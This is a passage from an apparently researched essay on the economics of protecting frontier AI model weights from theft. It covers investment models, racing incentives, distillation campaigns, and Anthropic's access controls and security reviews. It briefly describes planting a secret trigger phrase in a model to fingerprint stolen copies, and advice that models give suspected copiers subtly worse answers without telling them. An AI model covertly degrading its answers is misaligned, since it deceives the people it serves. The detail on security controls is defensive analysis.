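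Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how its products could harm everyone else. As a starting point, he offers a register of 103 AI risks that he built with the charity Oxfam. It records who was harmed, such as people whom a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagged. Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort more than results.

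A prospectus is written for investors, so it cannot show how much Anthropic cares about the public, and none of Chakravorti's examples involves theft. His point still applies to model weights. An investor estimating what a stolen model would cost Anthropic need not consider the harm to a hospital that the thief attacks. Chakravorti also expects some of the harm to the public to cost shareholders money eventually, for example through lawsuits, which would narrow the gap between the company's losses and the public's.

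Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a related complaint in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (2026). He accepts that many AI leaders act in good faith, but criticizes their companies for causing significant problems and then writing letters to ask governments and the security industry to deal with them.

### Are these harms too speculative?

Critics can fairly object that nobody has shown that a stolen frontier model has caused a disaster. Arnold and AI Frontiers describe what could happen without estimating how likely it is, and a government that paid to prevent every imaginable harm would waste a lot of money.

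But the developer's own loss is speculative too. Anthropic's market value is a guess about future income, and nobody knows how much a theft would reduce that value. Counting this loss while ignoring the public's because it is uncertain would be inconsistent.

People also price disasters that have never happened. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and AI Frontiers has published a proposal to do the same for the most severe AI risks. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $1 trillion is an average loss of $1 billion a year, which would justify spending a lot on security that worked. But it is hard to know whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million.

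Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act before they have good evidence may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting is especially risky for model weights because strong security takes years to build and a theft cannot be undone.

The objection is stronger as a claim about the size of the harm. The harm from a theft includes only what the thief could not have done without it. CBS News reports that researchers see China's open-weight models closing the gap with American ones. If a rival could download an equally good model six months later, the theft would put it only six months ahead of where it would have been. That might matter little in a contest over which country leads in AI, but it could be long enough to release a pathogen or decrypt years of recorded messages.

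## A simple model of how much security a developer would buy

People who think a developer's own stake gives it enough incentive and people who worry about harm to outsiders disagree about how much security a developer will buy. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much an ordinary company should buy, and the model is simple enough to represent both views.

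### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb consider a company that already has some security and is deciding how much more to buy. A theft would cost it L. If it adds nothing, the chance of a theft is v. It can spend an extra amount z to lower that chance, and a measures how well the money works. Each extra dollar does less than the one before, because the company buys the most useful measures first. One of the curves they use has this shape:

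chance of theft = v / (1 + az)

If a is 2 per billion dollars, the first $500 million halves the chance of a theft. Halving it again takes another $1 billion, and the next halving takes $2 billion more.

The company wants the smallest possible total of security spending and expected loss:

total = z + vL / (1 + az)

It should keep spending as long as an extra dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. On this curve an extra dollar cuts it by avL / (1 + az)², so the company stops when that equals 1. Solving for z gives its best choice:

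z = (√(avL) − 1) / a

Because of the square root, a company with four times as much to lose spends only about twice as much. If avL is 1 or less, it isn't worth spending anything.

Gordon and Loeb are best known for showing that, for two families of curves including this one, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on additional security. On this curve the limit is 25%. The expected loss is usually much smaller than the loss itself. A company with a 10% chance of losing $1 billion has an expected loss of $100 million, so under the 37% limit it should spend at most $37 million more on security.

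Their other family of curves describes information that is very expensive to protect once it is highly exposed. In one example, the company should spend nothing extra if the chance of a breach is below about 10%, because the information is already fairly safe, or above about 70%, because the money would achieve too little. A developer could likewise decide not to spend more if it expected a determined intelligence agency to get in regardless of the developer's defenses.

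### Adding outside harm

The 2002 model counts only the company's own loss. In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015), Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added the harm to everyone else. If that harm is E, the company still chooses z by looking at L, but the best choice for everyone depends on L + E:

best z for everyone = (√(av(L + E)) − 1) / a

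They showed that outside harm raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the expected outside harm.

The table applies both formulas to model weights. All of its inputs are invented. It assumes a 30% chance of theft in a year if the developer adds no security, and sets the parameter *a* to 2 per billion dollars. The percentages in brackets are the remaining chances of theft.

| Private loss | Outside harm | What the developer spends in a year | What would be best for everyone |
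|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $500 billion | $2.2 billion (5.5%) | $8.6 billion (1.7%) |
| $500 billion | $500 billion | $8.2 billion (1.7%) | $11.7 billion (1.2%) |
| $500 billion | $5,000 billion | $8.2 billion (1.7%) | $28.2 billion (0.5%) |

In the top row, the developer stops spending at $2.2 billion because another $100 million would save it only about $96 million. The same $100 million would save everyone, including the developer, a total of about $1.06 billion.

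When the private loss rises to $500 billion, the developer still spends too little, but the gap is smaller. Compared with the best choice, its decision costs everyone about $14.7 billion a year in the top row and $1.5 billion in the middle row. This supports the case for leaving security to developers, since a clumsy rule could easily waste more than $1.5 billion.

The bottom row supports their opponents' view, because if the outside harm and the private loss both grow tenfold, the best spending is again more than three times what the developer chooses.

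The results also depend on how much spending reduces the risk of theft. If a is 1 instead of 2, the developer in the top row spends $2.9 billion and still faces a 7.7% chance of theft, while the best amount rises to $11.8 billion. When security tools are weaker, the developer spends more but is less safe, and the gap between its spending and the best amount widens. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a reason to expect weaker tools. It models an arms race in which a dollar of AI-based defence buys less protection as attackers use AI to adapt to it.

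Some thefts may be impossible to prevent. Suppose 20 of the 30 percentage points come from states that no budget would stop, and spending can reduce only the other 10. The developer in the top row would then spend $1.1 billion, and the best amount would be $4.7 billion.

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assume a company that considers only its average loss, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, and Gordon and Loeb note that such caution would raise the best level of spending. The model therefore probably understates how much security the public would want against harm as large as $500 billion.

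### Attackers who respond

Gordon and Loeb also assume that attackers do not react to better security. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adapts a Cold War model of weapons deployment to let attackers react. The defender chooses its security first. The attacker then decides how many times to try, and stops when another attempt would cost more than it is likely to bring in.

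Suppose a foreign government would gain $50 billion from a developer's weights, and each serious attempt to steal them costs it $50 million. The government will give up only if each attempt has less than a 0.1% chance of success. Ebel and Mitra call the developer's cost of getting the chance that low the "price of deterrence". If the weights became ten times as valuable to the government, the developer would have to push the chance below 0.01%. So a more valuable model can be harder to protect as well as more worth protecting.

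As security improves from a poor level, the attacker at first tries harder because it needs more attempts to get in, then cuts back and eventually stops. A defender that buys a moderate amount of security can therefore get poor value for it. Ebel and Mitra found that the defender's best choice is always to deter the attacker completely, spend some smaller amount, or spend nothing extra. A small change in the defender's starting position can change which of these is best. In one of their examples, both sides have $100,000 at stake and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. The defender should pay for full deterrence unless an attempt would succeed more than about 80% of the time without extra security, in which case it should spend nothing extra.

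The 37% limit also disappears. Because full deterrence stops every attack, a defender may rationally spend almost as much as the theft would cost it. Developers may therefore have a stronger incentive than Gordon and Loeb's formula suggests. But Ebel and Mitra model an attacker who wants money, and an intelligence agency with an assured budget and government orders may keep trying at a loss.

### When security comes in steps

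The benefits of security spending may not rise as smoothly as the curve suggests, because completing half of a large step, such as the one from SL3 to SL4, might achieve very little. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that companies often have to buy security in large pieces, but treated a smooth curve as a reasonable approximation. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) drops that assumption and finds that a company expecting a technological shift might sometimes do better to spend less.

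Suppose that defending against states costs $10 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 5%, and that no cheaper version works. These numbers are also invented, and they are more pessimistic than the smooth curve, on which the same reduction would cost $2.25 billion. Each year the programme saves the developer, on average, 15% of its private loss from a theft. The developer will therefore pay the $10 billion only if that loss is more than about $67 billion, roughly 4% of Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading.

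A developer with a private loss of $50 billion would refuse the programme, because it would save the developer only $7.5 billion. If the outside harm is $500 billion, that refusal would be very costly, because the programme would save the developer and everyone else a combined $82.5 billion. A developer with a private loss of $70 billion would buy the programme, which would close the gap completely, whereas on the smooth curve a larger stake only narrows it.

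Different assumptions about the programme move the threshold a long way:

| Cost per year | Yearly chance of theft | Loss needed to justify the programme |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | falls from 20% to 5% | $33 billion |
| $10 billion | falls from 20% to 5% | $67 billion |
| $10 billion | falls from 20% to 15% | $200 billion |
| $100 billion | falls from 20% to 5% | $667 billion |

The developer and the public use the same threshold but compare it with different losses. If the private loss is $50 billion and the total loss is $550 billion, the developer would buy only the cheapest programme, while the public would want any programme except the most expensive.

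### What decides the dispute

Whether a developer buys protection against states depends mainly on three quantities: its private loss, the cost of stopping states, and the share of the outside harm that comes back to it. Lawsuits, fines, insurance premiums or angry governments could all return some of that harm. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a model of when companies should publish their weights, writes a private lab's goal as its profit minus some fraction of the harm. Applied to theft, this gives a simple rule. The developer buys the programme if

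private loss + (share × outside harm) > yearly cost / reduction in the yearly chance of theft

In the $10 billion example, a developer with a private loss of $50 billion is about $17 billion short of the threshold. If the outside harm is $500 billion, returning just over 3% of it to the developer would be enough to reach the threshold. With a private loss of only $10 billion, it would take about 11%. On the smooth curve, a small share has less effect. Returning 10% of the outside harm would raise the developer's spending from $2.2 billion to $3.4 billion, still far below the best amount of $8.6 billion.

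The exact size of the outside harm matters fairly little here. In the $10 billion example, the public would want the programme if a theft did more than about $17 billion of harm to outsiders, so it would still want the programme if the $500 billion figure were 25 times too high. The exact figure would matter much more if stopping states were very expensive, or if a thief could easily get a similar model another way. Commey treats theft as one of several routes to a model, along with independent development, distillation and foreign releases, and adds up the rates at which they succeed. In his baseline, a sophisticated adversary obtains an adequate substitute after about a year on average. If theft accounted for half of the combined rate, stopping it would delay the adversary by only about another year.

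A company can recover some of the benefit of its caution if customers pay more for a better product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, used one of Gordon and Loeb's curves to study a company that sells a model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The businesses pay more for a safer model, but they keep part of the benefit, so the company may still invest too little. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and underinvestment is probably worse for weight theft because its victims may not be customers.

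So the self-interest view is right about state attackers if the private loss is above the threshold, or if stopping states costs more than the total loss to everyone would justify. It is wrong if the threshold lies between the private loss and the total loss, unless enough of the harm to others comes back to the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that closing the gaps in weight security would require substantial investment, which makes a low threshold unlikely but doesn't show how high it is.

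### Could better security make things worse?

So far the model treats every theft as bad for the public. Peter Jordan disputes this in *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that if anyone could steal any AI model, nobody would profit much from training one, so companies would invest less. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, could dominate everyone else, so they would all race to be first. Small improvements in security might therefore encourage a dangerous race.

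*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, another forum post, applies the same reasoning to rival states. Good security keeps the loser from quickly copying the winner's model, which makes winning more valuable and losing worse. The post presents this as a plausible side effect and doesn't claim that security does more harm than good. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise suggests that the threat of cyberattacks could keep leading countries from rushing ahead, but calls the point inconclusive, partly because AI may help developers prevent such attacks.

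A formal model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives Jordan some support. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab wants to arrive first and win a commercial prize, but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In Gan's illustrative numbers, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they agreed on the pace that was jointly best for them, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6%. Labs that published all their discoveries immediately would also slow to that pace, because none of them could get ahead.

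Theft is only partly like this, because a thief doesn't share the developer's discoveries with anyone else. Still, anything that makes arriving early less decisive slows Gan's race. When a head start counts for half as much, the period lasts about 29 months and the risk falls to 49%. When it counts for twice as much, the labs finish in under 15 months and the risk rises to 81%.

But theft could also add a competitor. In Gan's model, adding a fourth lab speeds up the race as much as doubling the value of a head start does. Theft could make the race more dangerous if it turned a state that was far behind into a serious contender. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, the thieves that matter most here.

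In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, companies race to build AGI once the market is large enough, even though they would be better off on average if nobody built it. If better security makes the prize larger, it could push companies into that race.

Jordan thought states could almost certainly steal OpenAI's models, and was puzzled that investors had still put $40 billion into the company in one funding round. Perhaps investors think a theft would cost them little, because the thief would still lack data centres and the developer's next model. But in that case better security would not make racing much more profitable. It would do so only if theft threatened most of the developer's future income, and then the developer would have a strong reason to buy security anyway. As an argument about companies, Jordan's objection is therefore weakest in the cases with the widest security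 gap.

It is stronger as an argument about governments, which may care a great deal about a lead that is worth little to the developer's shareholders. The Gordon-Loeb model can account for a slower race by subtracting its benefit from the harm to outsiders. Suppose that in the top row of the earlier table, a theft would do $500 billion of harm to outsiders but also $200 billion of good by slowing the race. The best spending would then be $6.7 billion, still three times what the developer chooses. The developer would be spending too much only if the good outweighed the harm to outsiders.

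That seems unlikely if the harm comes mainly from misuse. Jordan says he ignored misuse to keep the post short, and that the case for better security is much stronger for anyone who worries most about misuse. A government might also secure its labs only after a first theft. By then its rival would have a copy of the stolen model, and both countries would have strong reasons to race to the next one.

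## How much a developer would lose if its weights were copied

The case for leaving security to developers depends on whether a theft would badly damage their business. A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and can keep selling the model, so it loses money only if customers leave or pay less, or if competitors catch up sooner. How much it loses depends on whether the thief is a rival company that sells the model, a criminal who publishes it or a government that uses it in secret.

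### A rival that sells the model

A company that sold a stolen model could charge less than the developer, because it would not have to recover the cost of training. It would probably operate from a country where American courts could not stop it, which would put off cautious customers such as banks.

A shortage of computing power could also limit a rival's sales from copied weights. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns that even Anthropic could run short, and would then have to limit usage, delay new customers or pay more for extra capacity. A rival with fewer chips could take only as many customers as it could serve. If the developer was also short of capacity, it could use the computing power freed by those customers to serve others on its waiting list, and might lose almost nothing.

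The developer would have a good chance of recognizing its own model. During training, it can teach the model to give a fixed, odd reply to a secret phrase. If a competitor's service gives the same reply, that service is almost certainly running on the stolen weights. Similar style or mistakes would be weaker evidence, because distillation copies those too, but a distilled model is unlikely to learn the reply to a phrase that nobody outside the company has typed. The test could fail if the thief retrained the model heavily enough to erase the reply.

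### A criminal who publishes it

A criminal might demand a ransom and publish the weights if the developer refused to pay. An activist who thinks AI should be free might publish them without asking for anything. Either way, the developer and its customers would soon find out.

This could cost more than losing customers to a single rival, because any company with spare chips could run the model. Some companies already run models at a large scale. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for its customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That is about twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. An American company would presumably refuse to run a stolen model, but companies in some other countries might not.

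The criminal could also sell copies privately to governments that are behind in AI. These governments might not pay much, since they can often download a similar model for free if they wait a few months.

### A state that uses it in secret

An intelligence agency that ran a stolen model in its own data centres would take no customers from the developer. The developer couldn't use the secret phrase to identify the stolen model, because it couldn't enter the phrase into the agency's copy, so it would have to detect the break-in to learn of the theft.

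The agency would have good reasons to keep the theft secret. Publishing the model would cause a diplomatic dispute and lead the developer to tighten its security, which might prevent the agency from stealing the next model.

Brundage worried about hacks that the public never hears of. Sometimes the developer will know about the theft and can fix the weakness without losing customers. In other cases, only the agency that stole the weights will know. A company that judges its security by the losses it has noticed would conclude that it was spending enough.

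Secret use could still hurt the developer later. The government might pass the model to companies in its own country, which could use it to train their own models without paying for access or having to evade the developer's monitoring. The developer would then face stronger competitors, but because it could not trace this loss to a theft, it would have little reason to spend money on preventing it.

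### How quickly weights lose their value

A stolen model is worth less once anyone can download one that is just as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long that takes. For each major open-weight model, he compared its release date with the date a public closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) first scored at least as well on the same tests.

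Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026. Sixty-four days later, on 4 November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Fable 5.1's score. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, 93 days after Fable 5.1's release. A thief who copied Fable 5.1 on the day it came out would therefore have had about two months before everyone else could download an equally good model.

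The delay varies a lot and has not clearly shrunk. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, used different tests and found an average delay of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a delay of about 4.4 months, using data from the research organisation METR on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

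The lag is longer for some dangerous skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model for hacking and related tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. A stolen model would therefore stay useful to a hacker for longer than to a company selling a general chatbot. This widens the security gap, because the developer's commercial loss shrinks while the copy can still do unusual damage.

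Test scores may also make open models look better than they are, since a company can train a model to score highly on well-known tests. All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models.

### The cost of running a stolen model

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that the growing cost of running AI models reduces the value of stealing them. Developers once improved models mainly by enlarging pre-training, the training stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They now also let models reason for longer before answering, which uses more inference compute (the computing power needed to run a model) for each answer.

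Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes the total computing power that a model uses over its lifetime with a simple formula:

total ≈ (N × D) + post-training + (N × d × I)

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training data, d is the number of answers it gives, and I is the number of tokens in each answer. Post-training is the training that follows pre-training. The two large terms, for pre-training and for running the model, both contain N, so running the model costs more than pre-training it once it has produced more tokens than it was trained on.

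Ord roughly estimates that a model like GPT-4 is trained on 10 trillion tokens and uses 1,000 tokens per answer. After 10 billion answers, it would have used as many tokens as in pre-training. If it used 100 times as many tokens to reason about each question, it would reach that point after only 100 million answers. A thief selling the model on the scale of today's leading companies would therefore pay far more to run it than the theft had saved.

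The saving also shrinks over time because better methods and chips make it cheaper to train a model of a given ability. Ord uses an estimate that this cost falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that cost $400 million to train would cost about $100 million to reproduce a year later.

The argument works well for a rival with many customers but less well for an intelligence agency, which may need far fewer answers. If the agency asked a million difficult questions and the model used 100,000 tokens on each, the total would be 100 billion tokens, or 1% of the 10 trillion in Ord's example. By copying the weights, the agency would avoid almost the whole cost of the model.

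Ord also assumed for this argument that pre-training would stay at roughly the level of GPT-4, but training as a whole kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 24 times as much computing power as training GPT-4, although it labels the Grok figure speculative.

Some of that growth may fit another possibility Ord considers, in which developers use long reasoning during training. A model reasons at length about many problems, and the developer trains its successor to reach the same answers more directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its final version could play at the level of a human professional without looking ahead, because training had put that ability into the weights. Ord thinks it is unclear how much this method will improve language models. If it improves them a lot, a thief will get more ability from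 the weights and pay less to use it.

### What the thief does not get

Someone who stole only the weights would usually not get the developer's research methods, although a model trained on the company's internal documents might reveal them if prompted. But Brundage points out that these methods are already hard to protect. Employees often move between companies and can pass on a good idea in a sentence or two.

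A thief also has to win customers. PitchBook estimated in mid-2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had 54% of the business market. PitchBook's analysts thought that open-weight models had narrowed the gap in test scores without becoming as deeply embedded in customers' systems. A stolen copy of Claude would also lack those ties to customers' systems.

Cloutier and colleagues report a more worrying view among investors, who think that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualized revenue. If customers will accept a slightly weaker model at a much lower price, competition could destroy the developers' profit margins. But open-weight models would do this without any theft, so a theft would add less to the developers' losses.

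What a developer spent on training is a poor guide to this loss. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used about one-eleventh as much computing power in training as OpenAI's GPT-5. It scored 148 on Epoch's scale, against 150 for GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier. If Moonshot could get so close with so much less computing power, stolen GPT-5 weights would have saved it only part of what OpenAI had paid. However, some of Moonshot's savings may have come from distillation.

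### When the loss would be large

A developer with a long lead over its competitors would lose more from a theft. If it were two years ahead, it could charge high prices for those two years, and a theft might end its ability to do so almost at once. Brundage wrote in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in general ability, so developers had little lead to lose.

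Unreleased models are probably the most valuable thing to steal, because rivals cannot distill a model they cannot use and the developer has not yet earned anything from it. Raschka notes that labs may have reached today's public scores much earlier with private models.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without such AI. Theft of a model with that ability could threaten the company's future in a way that theft of last month's public model could not, though some of the thief's gain would depend on having enough chips to run experiments.

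The developer could also lose money if customers trusted it less. A business that sends its code and documents to an AI company may reasonably wonder whether they are safe if the company can't protect its most valuable file. But businesses that find it hard to switch to a better model would also find it hard to leave after a theft. Equifax kept most of its clients after a breach that was much more relevant to its work.

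### What leaks without a break-in

Developers already lose some of the value of their models to companies that have never broken into their networks. The September 2026 warning about distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It said that these companies had taken billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, and that distillation was the core of their strategy for developing AI. The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training a model misleading because it left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained this way.

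The companies bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which helped them get around restrictions on users in China. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, according to the warning, some accounts sent thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. MiniMax redirected its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it. DeepSeek prompted models to write out their reasoning step by step, which teaches a student model how to solve problems as well as what the answers are.

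OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar complaints about Chinese companies earlier in the year, and the White House accused foreign groups of distillation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International reports that a congressional committee found Chinese users kept their access through resellers and intermediaries after American labs tightened their controls. According to PC Gamer, the Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander".

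The September warning is not entirely reliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but according to Epoch AI they were released in August and September 2025, so the agencies may have got either the period or the list wrong. The agencies also think that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence that the government organized them. Distillation is also common in legitimate research, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from writers and artists who say that the companies trained models on their work illegally.

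If the figures are roughly right, the amount of text was surprisingly small. Ten billion tokens would be 0.1% of the 10 trillion in Ord's example of a training run, and Fireworks processes 10 billion in well under a minute. Either a small amount of well-chosen text can transfer a lot of ability, or the agencies exaggerated how much the six companies depended on this text.

Moonshot's experience suggests that distillation is no substitute for having the weights. The agencies say that it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models when it came out in the summer, and by Raschka's measure it scored below Fable 5. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's score in November, about five months after Fable 5 came out.

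Anthropic's revenue grew enormously while other companies were copying part of its models' ability through distillation. It might have grown faster otherwise, but the copying plainly did not ruin the company. Theft of the weights would do more damage, but only until the copiers would have caught up anyway.

Successful defences against distillation would increase both a developer's loss from a theft and the thief's gain. The agencies advise developers to give suspected copiers subtly worse answers without telling them. If that works, open-weight models may fall further behind and stolen weights will stay valuable for longer.

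### Rough estimates of the loss

The estimates below are for a developer about the size of Anthropic, with $65 billion in yearly revenue and a market value of $1.75 trillion. They depend on guesses about how customers would react, so they are useful only for judging whether a loss is likely to be closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

In the low estimate, a rival that sells the model takes 5% of the developer's sales for three months, which is about $0.8 billion. In the high estimate, it takes 15% for a year, or almost $10 billion. If a criminal publishes the weights, the developer might lose between 10% of its sales for three months and 30% for seven months, or roughly $2 billion to $11 billion. These figures are lost revenue, and the lost profit would be smaller because the developer would not have to pay to serve those customers.

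A theft that becomes public could also damage trust. If this developer's shares fell by the Council of Economic Advisers' average of 0.8%, it would lose $14 billion in market value. The high estimates in the last column add this $14 billion to lost sales, which probably counts some losses twice.

| What happens | Would the developer know? | Lost sales | Total private loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival sells a released model | Probably, by testing the rival's service | $1 billion to $10 billion | $1 billion to $24 billion |
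| A criminal publishes a released model | Yes | $2 billion to $11 billion | $2 billion to $25 billion |
| A state uses a released model in secret | Perhaps never | $0 to $2 billion | $0 to $5 billion |
| A competitor or state takes an unreleased model that speeds up AI research | Perhaps never | Mostly in later years | $18 billion to $110 billion |

The high estimate for theft by a state assumes that companies in that country use the stolen model to take 5% of the developer's sales for six months, and that the theft has a one-in-four chance of becoming public.

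The range for the unreleased model is the least certain, running from 1% of the developer's market value to the Council's 6.3% average for five thefts of intellectual property. If that average also applied to released models, the estimates for the rival and the criminal would be several times too low. But released models lose their value within months, and the companies the Council studied may have lost secrets that stayed valuable for years.

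These estimates weaken the case for leaving protection against states to developers. A developer would pay for SL4 mainly to stop states, but on these assumptions it would lose at most $5 billion if a state secretly used a released model. In the earlier hypothetical example, even the cheapest programme for stopping states was worth buying only if a theft would cost the developer at least $33 billion.

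An unreleased model that could do AI research might be worth that much to its developer. The developer might therefore pay to stop states from stealing the model before its release, and then have much less reason to keep paying. The public would still need the protection, because a state could use the stolen model to attack other people for months after the developer had replaced it.

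## How secure the developers are and what more security would cost them

A developer that considered only its own losses would guard its weights well against criminals and rival companies, and less well against foreign governments. OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences in late 2026 look much like that. Self-interest may not be the whole explanation, though, because a determined intelligence agency is hard to stop even for a company that wants to.

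### Spies, visitors and job applicants

Frontier developers worry about espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". In August 2025 OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

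Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own employees. It also has a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had tried to get jobs at the company, and that foreign states or competitors might pressure employees after they were hired.

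These precautions cost little compared with training a model, and most of them hardly slow research. Many also protect something whose loss would hurt the developer directly. For example, a closed meeting room stops a visitor from overhearing a new training method, which Brundage argued someone can give away in a sentence or two. The precautions are therefore evidence that developers take spies seriously, but not of how much they would spend to protect outsiders.

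### How Anthropic guards its weights

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls on access to the company's model weights. Several of them make a stolen password less useful. Staff log in with physical security keys, and only Anthropic-managed devices can reach the systems that hold the weights. The most powerful cloud accounts require a new login every hour. The system refuses requests from outside approved parts of the network, even with valid login details.

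Other controls limit what an intruder can do after getting in. Employees' computers run only software that Anthropic has approved, and the network is divided into zones so that a break-in to one does not give access to the rest. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights. Cloud settings stop anyone from saving the weights outside the protected area, and a central system monitors for unusual activity.

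Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which works because the weights are so large. Stealing a two-terabyte model would take about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second. At one megabyte per second it would take about 23 days, giving the security team a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic has not published its actual limits.

Controls like these would have hampered the Equifax hackers, but they are weaker against people who already have authorized access. Anthropic says its protections do not cover "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The label depends on a person's job rather than their skill, so it includes the employees best placed to steal a model.

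Anthropic excludes two other kinds of attacker: state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, and roughly ten non-state organisations that have the resources of a state and can build new attacks from zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker).

Anthropic published a second *Risk Report* (2026) in August. By then it had released more capable models, but its protections still aimed to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, according to the cybersecurity blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic wrote that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet stop skilled insiders and states. It removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version without saying which six, so outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work in practice.

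The August report also disclosed that Anthropic has an unreleased model, which it calls Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thinks its theft would be extremely bad and criticizes the company for leaving states out of scope. A developer's commercial reason to protect a model is strongest before release. If that reason were enough to make Anthropic protect its models against states, unreleased models like Model 2 should have been the first to get that protection.

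### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes the newspaper's report.

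Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

A reviewer without access could rate a company too low by missing a protection that it keeps secret, or too high by crediting it with a policy that its staff do not follow. An outsider who read Equifax's rule on urgent fixes, for example, would have thought the company safer than it was. Anthropic's objection therefore makes the exact rating less certain but gives little reason to think that Anthropic is safer than its rating.

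The objection matters less for attacks by states, because Anthropic itself reports that it is not protected against them. The evidence for OpenAI is thinner, mainly the anonymous ratings and Rosen's opinion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) adds that the ratings apply to whole companies, not particular models, so either company might guard its newest model better than its rating suggests.

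The developers' security has probably improved since 2024. That year, the consulting firm Gladstone AI, which advises US federal agencies, met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. The Washington Times (2024) summarized Gladstone's findings by calling security at some top labs "pitiful". Gladstone and the 2026 reviewers used different methods, so comparing their findings can't show how much security has improved.

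### What stronger security would involve

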